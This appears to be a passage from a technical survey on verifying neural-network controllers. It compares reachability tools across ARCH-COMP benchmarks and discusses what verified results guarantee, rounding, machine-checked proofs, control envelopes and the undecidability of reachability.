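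CORA may still be able to solve the benchmark despite this result. Its team chose settings that balance precision against time, and spent 412 seconds on recursive splitting for the standard navigation controller. Sasaki and colleagues report no recursive splitting on this benchmark. The symbolic zonotopes of Trapiello and colleagues also failed on a double pendulum with ranges this wide when they did not split the set. The initial set seems too wide for a single zonotope-based run.

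All three tools show that the "more robust" controller violates its requirement, which is to keep all states between −1.5 and 1.5, though only for 0.4 seconds. CROWN-Reach finds a violation by simulating from a start with all four states at 1.3. In JuliaReach's analysis, the violation occurs within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. The more robust controller faces a stricter requirement, so this result does not mean that it is worse.

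### Spacecraft docking

No tool has proved the docking benchmark for the full initial set, although it has only four states and a linear plant. A spacecraft approaches another one and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance d between them:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n·d, with n = 0.001027.

Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear requirement, the only one in the competition. But this cannot explain why CORA's reachable set explodes, because the set does not depend on the requirement.

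The plant's dynamics cannot account for the growth either. Without thrust, a velocity of 0.28 moves the spacecraft about 11 metres in 40 seconds, so the range of each position would widen from 36 metres to just under 60. Any further growth must come from how the analysis encloses the thrust.

The form of the requirement also doesn't easily explain JuliaReach's partial result, because JuliaReach proves the same nonlinear requirement when the initial velocities lie between −0.14 and 0.14. This narrower range greatly increases the safety margin. If both positions are 70 and both velocities have magnitude 0.28, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the margin is only 0.007 before any error from the analysis. Halving the velocities raises it to 0.205.

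A user could replace the requirement with stricter linear conditions. The distance is at least (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the two position coordinates. An octagon inside the circle of allowed velocities turns the speed limit into eight linear inequalities. If the octagon's corners point along the axes and diagonals, the whole initial set satisfies these conditions. The curved requirement is therefore less of an obstacle than the thin margin, though CORA's first obstacle is its exploding enclosure.

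### CartPole

In the CartPole benchmark, a cart must balance a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 control periods, while no other benchmark has more than 50. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent updates make the enclosures looser.

CartPole's requirement applies from 8 seconds onward, after 400 periods. If overapproximation widened the enclosure by only one percent per period, it would be 54 times too wide by then. The enclosure must also shrink a hundredfold, because the position and the angle start between −0.1 and 0.1 and must stay between −0.001 and 0.001 from that point on.

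The result is consistent with the argument that frequent updates can hurt, but the goal is also the narrowest in the competition, so the result does not isolate the effect of the updates. CORA's proof for the smaller initial set suggests that it may be close to a proof for the full set. If the enclosure grew in proportion to the initial set, the enclosure for the full set would end at most 2.5 times as wide as the goal allows.

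### Changes since 2025

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, used the same 12 benchmarks and server. For the four tools that returned in 2026, every listed verdict is the same in 2025 and 2026. Results also changed little from 2024 to 2025, with one additional proof, by CORA.

JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 minutes, and its time for TORA with the ReLU controller fell from 232 seconds to 66 seconds. CORA's time for the airplane rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds, although Sasaki and colleagues describe its times as broadly comparable to those of 2025. A difference of a factor of two or three between short runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in speed.

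The 2025 results also include NNV, the tool based on star sets. Comparing NNV with CORA is close to a controlled experiment, because NNV also uses CORA to enclose the plant's motion.

| Benchmark (2025) | CORA (s) | NNV (s) | NNV's pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 3.8 | 99.5 | 1,400 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 3.2 | 63.5 | 768 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 6.0 | 118.3 | 384 |

NNV left the unicycle, attitude control and quadrotor benchmarks unknown, while CORA proved all three. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention no splitting for CORA on these benchmarks. Unless the plant settings also differed a great deal, the difference must come mainly from how the tools enclose the network and how much precision they lose when passing sets between the network and the plant.

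Comparisons with earlier years need more care, because the benchmarks changed. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 competition as the first on shared hardware. Three tools attempted ten benchmarks that year. The single pendulum's initial angle went up to 1.2 in 2023 but only 1.175 in 2026, so a 2026 proof covers a smaller set than the 2023 version required.

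Fixed benchmarks make progress visible, but they also give the teams years to tune their tools to 12 known problems. The tools will probably do worse than these results on a first attempt at a new system.

### Comparisons outside the competition

*Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces the verifier CLIPPER and compares it with other tools on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 competition. It also measures the size of the final set, which the competition does not. CORA's final set had the smallest volume on six instances, CLIPPER's on two, and immrax's and CROWN-Reach's on one each. This is good evidence for the accuracy of CORA's enclosures, especially because it comes from the developers of a competing tool.

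CORA and CROWN-Reach did worse in *Closing the Loop* than in the competition. CORA solved eight of the 12 instances, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. CORA was inconclusive on the airplane and attitude control benchmarks, both of which it settled within seven seconds in the competition. *Closing the Loop* had to modify CROWN-Reach to handle discrete time, which may explain part of its drop. For CORA, the different models and settings are more likely reasons. A tool's success rate can change considerably when someone else runs it on slightly different versions of the same benchmarks.

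For networks without a plant, *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) tests a semidefinite method on tanh networks whose inputs all range from −1 to 1. CORA's output bounds were 10.0 to 36.4 percent wider than the semidefinite method's, and the gap generally grew with the number of neurons per layer. But CORA was the fastest of the tools, taking at most 0.13 seconds per network. Verifying a control loop involves enclosing the network's output dozens of times, so this speed can be worth the looser bounds. However, a loss of this size in every control period can also make a proof fail.

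### The 2022 timing comparison

Kochdumper and colleagues published the comparison that established polynomial zonotopes as a method for verifying neural control loops. The table compares their times in seconds with those of the fastest other tool on each benchmark. B1 to B5 are standard plants with two or three states.

| Benchmark | Activation | Fastest other tool | Its time | Polynomial zonotopes |
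|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Sigmoid | POLAR | 23 | 2 |
| B1 | Tanh | POLAR | 25 | 8 |
| B2 | Sigmoid | Verisig 2.0 | 8 | 1 |
| B2 | Tanh | POLAR | 3 | Failed |
| B3 | Sigmoid | POLAR | 37 | 3 |
| B3 | Tanh | POLAR | 38 | 3 |
| B4 | Sigmoid | POLAR | 4 | 1 |
| B4 | Tanh | POLAR | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | Sigmoid | POLAR | 25 | 2 |
| B5 | Tanh | POLAR | 31 | 2 |
| TORA | ReLU | Sherlock | 30 | 13 |
| Cruise control | ReLU | JuliaReach | 1 | 2 |
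| Cruise control | Tanh | POLAR | 312 | 2 |
| Unicycle | ReLU | JuliaReach | 93 | 3 |
| Airplane | ReLU | JuliaReach | 29 | 7 |
| Single pendulum | ReLU | Sherlock and JuliaReach | 1 | 1 |

The paper claims that its method is significantly faster than all other tools on all but two benchmarks, but its table shows three exceptions. The method was slower than JuliaReach on cruise control with a ReLU network, no faster on the single pendulum, and failed on B2 with a tanh network, which POLAR verified in three seconds.

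Kochdumper and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other tools' times from three earlier papers. This was sensible because each tool's developers had tuned its settings for those runs, but the runs were on different computers, so small differences in time are meaningless.

These ratios changed in the 2026 competition, where newer versions of the tools ran on the same server. On the unicycle, polynomial zonotopes were 31 times faster than JuliaReach in 2022, but JuliaReach was slightly faster in 2026. On TORA with the ReLU controller, polynomial zonotopes were 157 times faster in 2022 and 7 times faster in 2026. Polynomial zonotopes still compare well, but the 2022 figures no longer describe the difference between the tools.

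### Which limits the benchmarks test

According to Sasaki and colleagues, the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs or 6 outputs. These limits are of little use for predicting where the tools would fail, because difficulty depends on at least the number of states, the size of the network, the width of the initial set and the number of control periods.

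The benchmarks barely test how well the tools handle many states. Only the airplane and the quadrotor have more than six. The airplane violates its requirement, and JuliaReach finds the violation within seven control periods by following a single run, so no tool has to propagate a large 12-dimensional set over the full time horizon. The quadrotor is therefore the only benchmark with more than six states that requires a proof, and only six of its states are uncertain at the start. Zonotope methods have handled many more states in systems without a neural network, such as the chain of 30 water tanks.

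The effect of network size is also largely untested. Among the controllers whose sizes Sasaki and colleagues give, the largest single network is the one for spacecraft docking, with 512 hidden neurons. The largest for which a tool has proved the full requirement is the unicycle controller, with 500. The docking benchmark remains unsolved, but its wide initial set and thin margin could explain that just as well as the size of its network. Tools handle much larger networks in isolation. Kaulen and colleagues list CORA among the entrants for two sets of image classifiers, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but the errors in enclosing an image classifier do not feed back into its next input. Measuring the limit for control loops would require training controllers of increasing size for the same plant and requirement.

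Apart from CartPole, the competition's benchmarks run for 10 to 50 control periods, and no tool has a complete proof beyond 50. A benchmark's length in seconds can be misleading, because TORA with the ReLU controller runs for 20 seconds but has only 20 periods. A drone whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds goes through 600 periods in a one-minute flight, far more than the 50 covered by the longest complete proofs.

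Of the tools' limits, the benchmarks best test how wide the initial set can be. Four benchmarks in the table (the double pendulum, the quadrotor, docking and CartPole) have an "unknown" result from at least one tool, but for each of them some tool found a proof after splitting or shrinking the initial set. Attitude control has six uncertain states, two more than the double pendulum, but their ranges are only 0.01 wide instead of 0.3, and all three tools prove it in a few seconds with no reported splitting. For a plant with up to six uncertain states and a few dozen control periods, the width of the initial ranges is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of states.

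## What a verified result guarantees

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify the adaptive cruise control benchmark, but only for runs in which the car starts 79 to 100 metres behind the lead car at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and gets a constant braking command of −2. For the first five seconds of these runs, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds. The lead car is then still moving at about 23 m/s and slowing down, and the proofs do not cover what happens next. They also do not cover harder braking or a start 60 metres behind.

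A "verified" result means that every run of the model, from the given initial set and under the given disturbances, meets the requirement up to a given time. Althoff and colleagues define the reachable set over all initial states, all inputs that stay within their bounds at every moment, and all allowed parameter values. The proof therefore covers the worst combination of these, however unlikely. A "falsified" result has the same scope but needs only one violating run, so it doesn't show how many runs fail. We can't infer anything about the system's safety from an "unknown" result.

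A verified result also covers only the stated requirement. In the attitude control benchmark, a rigid body must avoid one small box in its six-dimensional state space for three seconds. The proof does not show that the controller turns the body to the desired attitude, and a useless controller might also avoid the box.

### Does the model match the real loop?

For the single pendulum, a change in the model can reverse the result. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove that the controller meets the requirement when the motor holds each torque for 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax models the feedback as continuous and finds that the same controller fails. Sasaki and colleagues simulate the pendulum from the corner of the initial set with the largest angle and velocity, and it misses the safe range at 0.5 seconds. The proofs and the failure can both be correct because they are about different systems.

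Holding the input constant over each control period can help a loop meet its specification, although in an earlier example it caused a loop that converges under continuous feedback to diverge. Take x′ = u with u = −2x, starting from x = 1. Under continuous feedback, the state at time 0.5 is about 0.368. With a control period of 0.05, each period multiplies the state by 0.9, which gives 0.349. The sampled loop gets closer to zero because it holds the input computed at the start of each period, when the state was larger. If x must be below 0.36 at time 0.5, the sampled loop passes and the continuous one fails. Something similar probably happens with the pendulum, where the loop with continuous feedback is the one that fails.

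Sasaki and colleagues report contradictory immrax results for the attitude control benchmark. Their results table lists it as falsified after 0.921 seconds, but their text describes it as verified. The table is more consistent with their closing discussion, which names attitude control as a case where continuous feedback can change the outcome. We should not rely on either result without rerunning the published code. The three tools that hold the control inputs constant between samples all prove the requirement, so only the result for continuous feedback is in doubt.

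On its other four instances, immrax's results agree with those of the tools that hold the inputs. So the feedback assumption often makes no difference, but one has to analyse both versions to know whether it does.

Discretising time changes the model too. Sasaki and colleagues use Euler's method to define discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. If the pendulum starts at an angle of 1.175 with a velocity of 0.2 and a constant acceleration of −2.2, its true angle after 0.5 seconds is 1.000, exactly at the limit. Ten Euler steps give 1.028, which violates the requirement.

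Real controllers also read noisy sensors and take time to compute their outputs. We can model sensor noise as an uncertain term in the network's input, and the delay by storing the previous control input as an extra state. Both usually make the enclosure larger.

### Fitting the uncertainty to measurements

Reachset conformance uses measured data to derive the disturbance bounds in a proof. A model is reachset conformant with a set of recorded test runs if its reachable set contains every measurement, given each test's initial state and inputs. If a measurement lies outside the reachable set, we enlarge the model's uncertainty, preferably as little as possible, until the set contains it.

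For example, suppose we test a real pendulum by applying a known torque for one control period of 0.05 seconds. In three tests, the measured change in velocity differs from the model's prediction by −0.002, 0.001 and 0.004. These differences span the interval [−0.002, 0.004], and dividing by 0.05 gives a disturbance between −0.04 and 0.08 in the angular acceleration. We can add this disturbance to the plant as an uncertain input and run the proof again.

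Althoff and colleagues list this among the new features of CORA v2026. The function `identify` finds a suitable model from data, and `conform` establishes conformance.

Conformance covers only the recorded tests. If a fourth test gives a difference of 0.006, the old bounds are too narrow and the proof no longer applies to this pendulum. The tests should therefore cover the states and torques that occur in the proof. It also helps to keep some test runs out of the fitting and use them to check the bounds. Wider bounds are safer but make the requirement harder to prove.

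### Rounding and program errors

The proofs behind these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ gives exactly 1. If this is the upper end of an interval, the computed interval is slightly too small and no longer encloses all the true values. A program can avoid this by always rounding lower ends down and upper ends up.

In 2016, CORA ignored rounding errors, including in its new interval arithmetic (Althoff and Grebenyuk, *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*). Earlier versions used the toolbox INTLAB, which handles rounding carefully, but INTLAB had become commercial. An equally careful replacement is hard to write because one cannot tell in advance how many digits of a function such as the sine or the exponential are needed to round its value correctly, a problem known as the table maker's dilemma.

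This statement is ten years old, and CORA has changed since. The v2026 manual suggests using a tolerance in the containment check to counteract floating-point errors. However, a positive tolerance can make the check accept a set that extends slightly beyond the safe set. Shrinking the safe set by a small margin before the check is better for a strict proof.

Rounding rarely matters when the margin is comfortable. The pendulum's linearization error is up to 0.0079 in the first step, while a single rounding error near 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶. A billion such errors, all in the same direction, would add up to only about 10⁻⁷. Rounding can matter when the margin is tiny or the computation amplifies errors.

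A neural network can amplify them enormously. Take again the plant x⁺ = x + u and the single-neuron version of the controller u = −1.5x, now with a much larger offset:

u = 1.5 · 10⁸ − 1.5 · max(0, x + 10⁸).

In exact arithmetic, this controller outputs −1.5x for every x above −10⁸. A verifier that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers gets almost the same result and proves that the state converges to zero. But networks often run with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 8 apart near 10⁸. Adding an x between −1 and 1 to 10⁸ has no effect at this precision, so the controller outputs 0 and a state of 1 stays at 1. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone could choose them to deceive a verifier. A strict proof has to cover the arithmetic of the deployed network, for example by treating its rounding error as a bounded disturbance.

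Programming errors may be the greater risk. CORA gave very few incorrect results at VNN-COMP, but for a safety-critical controller, even a low error rate is a good reason to confirm the result with a second tool that uses a different method.

### Checking zonotope proofs by machine

In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) try to remove the need to trust the numerical program. They name two gaps in current reachability tools. Rounding could hide a violation, and nobody has proved that the highly optimised code is correct, which would take a prohibitive amount of work. They therefore let the fast program find a result and have a theorem prover check it.

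A theorem prover accepts a conclusion only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Hellwig and colleagues use KeYmaera X, a prover for differential dynamic logic, which is a logic for stating and proving properties of programs that interact with differential equations.

They analyse a control envelope, which specifies the allowed control inputs for each state. The aim is to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. This takes the following steps:

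1. A numerical tool computes the envelope as a zonotope of states and inputs.
2. A conversion replaces the floating-point numbers with exact fractions.
3. KeYmaera X proves that a Taylor model encloses the plant's motion over one control period.
4. Two zonotopes enclose this Taylor model, one at the end of the period and one over the whole period.
5. KeYmaera X checks that the end set lies among the states for which the envelope allows an input, and that the whole-period set lies in the safe set.

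The prover's general arithmetic procedure would be too slow for the containment checks in item 5, because the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty generators. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use a witness, a small table of numbers that makes containment easy to check.

Suppose both zonotopes are centred at zero. The outer one has generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the inner one has (1.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.2). We can write the inner generators in terms of the outer ones:

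(1.1, 0.2) = 0.9 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (1, 1)

(0.3, 1.2) = 0.9 · (0, 1) + 0.3 · (1, 1)

The coefficients are a witness that the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one. A point of the inner zonotope with factors β₁ and β₂ is also a point of the outer one, with factors 0.9β₁, 0.9β₂ and 0.2β₁ + 0.3β₂. These factors are at most 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 in absolute value, so they stay within the allowed limit of 1.

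Finding the coefficients requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The solver can use fast floating-point arithmetic because Hellwig and colleagues allow the equations to be off by a small amount ε, provided the factors stay below 1 by a margin proportional to ε. The margin here is 0.1, far more than rounding requires. If the solver returns wrong coefficients, the check fails, so a bug in the solver cannot produce a false proof.

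Hellwig and colleagues test their method on a double integrator and a jet engine model, each with two states and no neural network. For the double integrator, they check the containment by looking at a plot and note that their rule could provide the formal proof. The printed error bound for its position is about 10⁻⁶ times the elapsed time, too small to cover the disturbance in the model, which can move the position by up to 0.1 times the elapsed time. The proof rules are an advance, but a fully machine-checked proof of a neural control loop would still need a formal enclosure of the network.

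### Proofs without a final time

A longer enclosure still ends at a final time, and the guarantee does not extend past it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (NeurIPS 2024) that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. Proving safety for all time requires an argument that does not follow the system period by period.

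One such argument uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and always holds afterwards. In the repeatable short proofs described earlier, the initial set is an invariant at the end of each cycle. Hellwig and colleagues use a similar idea for a single control period. The system may leave their invariant set between updates, as long as it stays in the safe set and returns by the next update. Requiring it to stay in the invariant set at every moment would rule out some safe controllers.

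A barrier certificate is a function B(x) that is at most zero on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set, and unable to rise above zero along any run. For the plant x′ = −x − x³ and the initial set [−0.6, 0.6], we can use B(x) = x² − 0.36. Its rate of change is −2x² − 2x⁴, which is never positive, so no run leaves [−0.6, 0.6]. The simple linearization method failed on this plant and initial set. Suitable functions are harder to find for larger systems. Teuber and colleagues write that verification of neural certificates in continuous time had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers.

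Their own method separates the physics from the network. Suppose a car approaches the one in front at a relative speed of 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If it first accelerates at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by 1.0 metre and the car then needs 10.2 metres to brake. Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap is more than 11.2 metres. A control envelope contains such a condition for every state and every possible acceleration.

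A proof in differential dynamic logic shows that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system from ever crashing. A network verifier then checks that the network's output obeys the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant. This check passes a set of states through the network without following the plant over time, so errors cannot accumulate from one control period to the next.

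The conditions are usually nonlinear, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations and check any suspected violations exactly. They implemented this for ReLU networks and applied it to the collision avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS, where they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all regions with violations in others.

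However, someone must first prove an envelope for the plant. Envelopes exist for well-studied problems such as cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance, but a new robot may not have one. The network must also satisfy the envelope in states that the system never reaches from the actual initial set, so a controller can fail this check even though bounded reachability analysis verifies it. The envelope also depends on modelling assumptions. In the cruise control example of Teuber and colleagues, the front car drives at a constant speed, so the proof does not cover sudden braking.

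### Why no algorithm can decide every case

No algorithm can decide for every neural control loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* by showing that such a loop can run any computer program, even when the plant only turns the control input into the next state.

Their proof uses two-counter machines, which have a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can increase a counter by one, decrease it by one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

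The loop's state consists of the current line number n and the two counters. In each control period, the network carries out one instruction. To carry out line 7 only when n is 7, it needs a switch that is 1 at n = 7 and 0 at every other whole number. ReLU neurons can compute one:

a = max(0, 1 − max(0, n − 7) − max(0, 7 − n)).

Suppose a is 1 when line 7 is active and 0 otherwise. If line 7 increases a counter, the network adds a to that counter. If line 7 is a jump that depends on a counter c, the network uses max(0, a − c), which is 1 only if the line is active and c is zero. The loop reaches the line with the stop instruction exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability for every loop would therefore also decide, for any given program, whether it stops, which is impossible.

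For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Deciding whether the program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The problem arises even in a small network with six hidden layers, three inputs and three outputs, and even with whole-number weights and a single initial state. One hidden layer also suffices if it may be as wide as necessary. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier result by Siegelmann and Sontag showing that the problem remains when neurons only output values between 0 and 1.

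The proof depends on unlimited time. We can find out whether a program stops within 50 steps by running it for 50 steps from its initial state. If the initial states form a polytope, the states that a linear plant with a ReLU controller can reach after each step form a finite union of polytopes, and we can check whether that union intersects the unsafe set. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to plants that switch between linear modes at the sampling instants. Checking one step at a time eventually finds any violation, but never ends if there is none.

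For nonlinear plants in continuous time, the exact reachable set usually cannot be computed, even for a short time span. A tool can still compute an enclosure because the enclosure may be larger than the exact set and the tool may return "unknown". The theorem rules out only a method that always answers yes or no correctly, so invariants and control envelopes can still prove many individual loops safe for all time.

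### A checklist for reading a claim of verification

| Question | What the claim should state | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which plant? | Equations, constants, and continuous or discrete time | Euler steps without an error bound |
| Which controller? | The exact network file, its scaling and its number format | Retraining or compression after the proof |
| How does the loop run? | Control period, held or continuous input, delays | A sampled controller with a continuous-feedback proof |
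| Which starting states? | The range of every state | "Reduced initial set" without numbers |
| Which disturbances? | Bounds, their source, and whether they may vary during a run | An unknown constant in place of a varying disturbance |
| Which requirement? | The safe, unsafe or goal set, and when it applies | A check at the sampling instants only |
| Until when? | The final time, or an invariant that holds forever | "Always safe" after a five-second analysis |
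| How much is proved? | Results for all pieces of the initial set | Unknown pieces missing from the total |
| How reliable is the computation? | Margin, treatment of rounding, second tool or machine-checked proof | A margin close to the numerical tolerance |
| Can others repeat it? | Code, settings and software versions | A plot as the only evidence |
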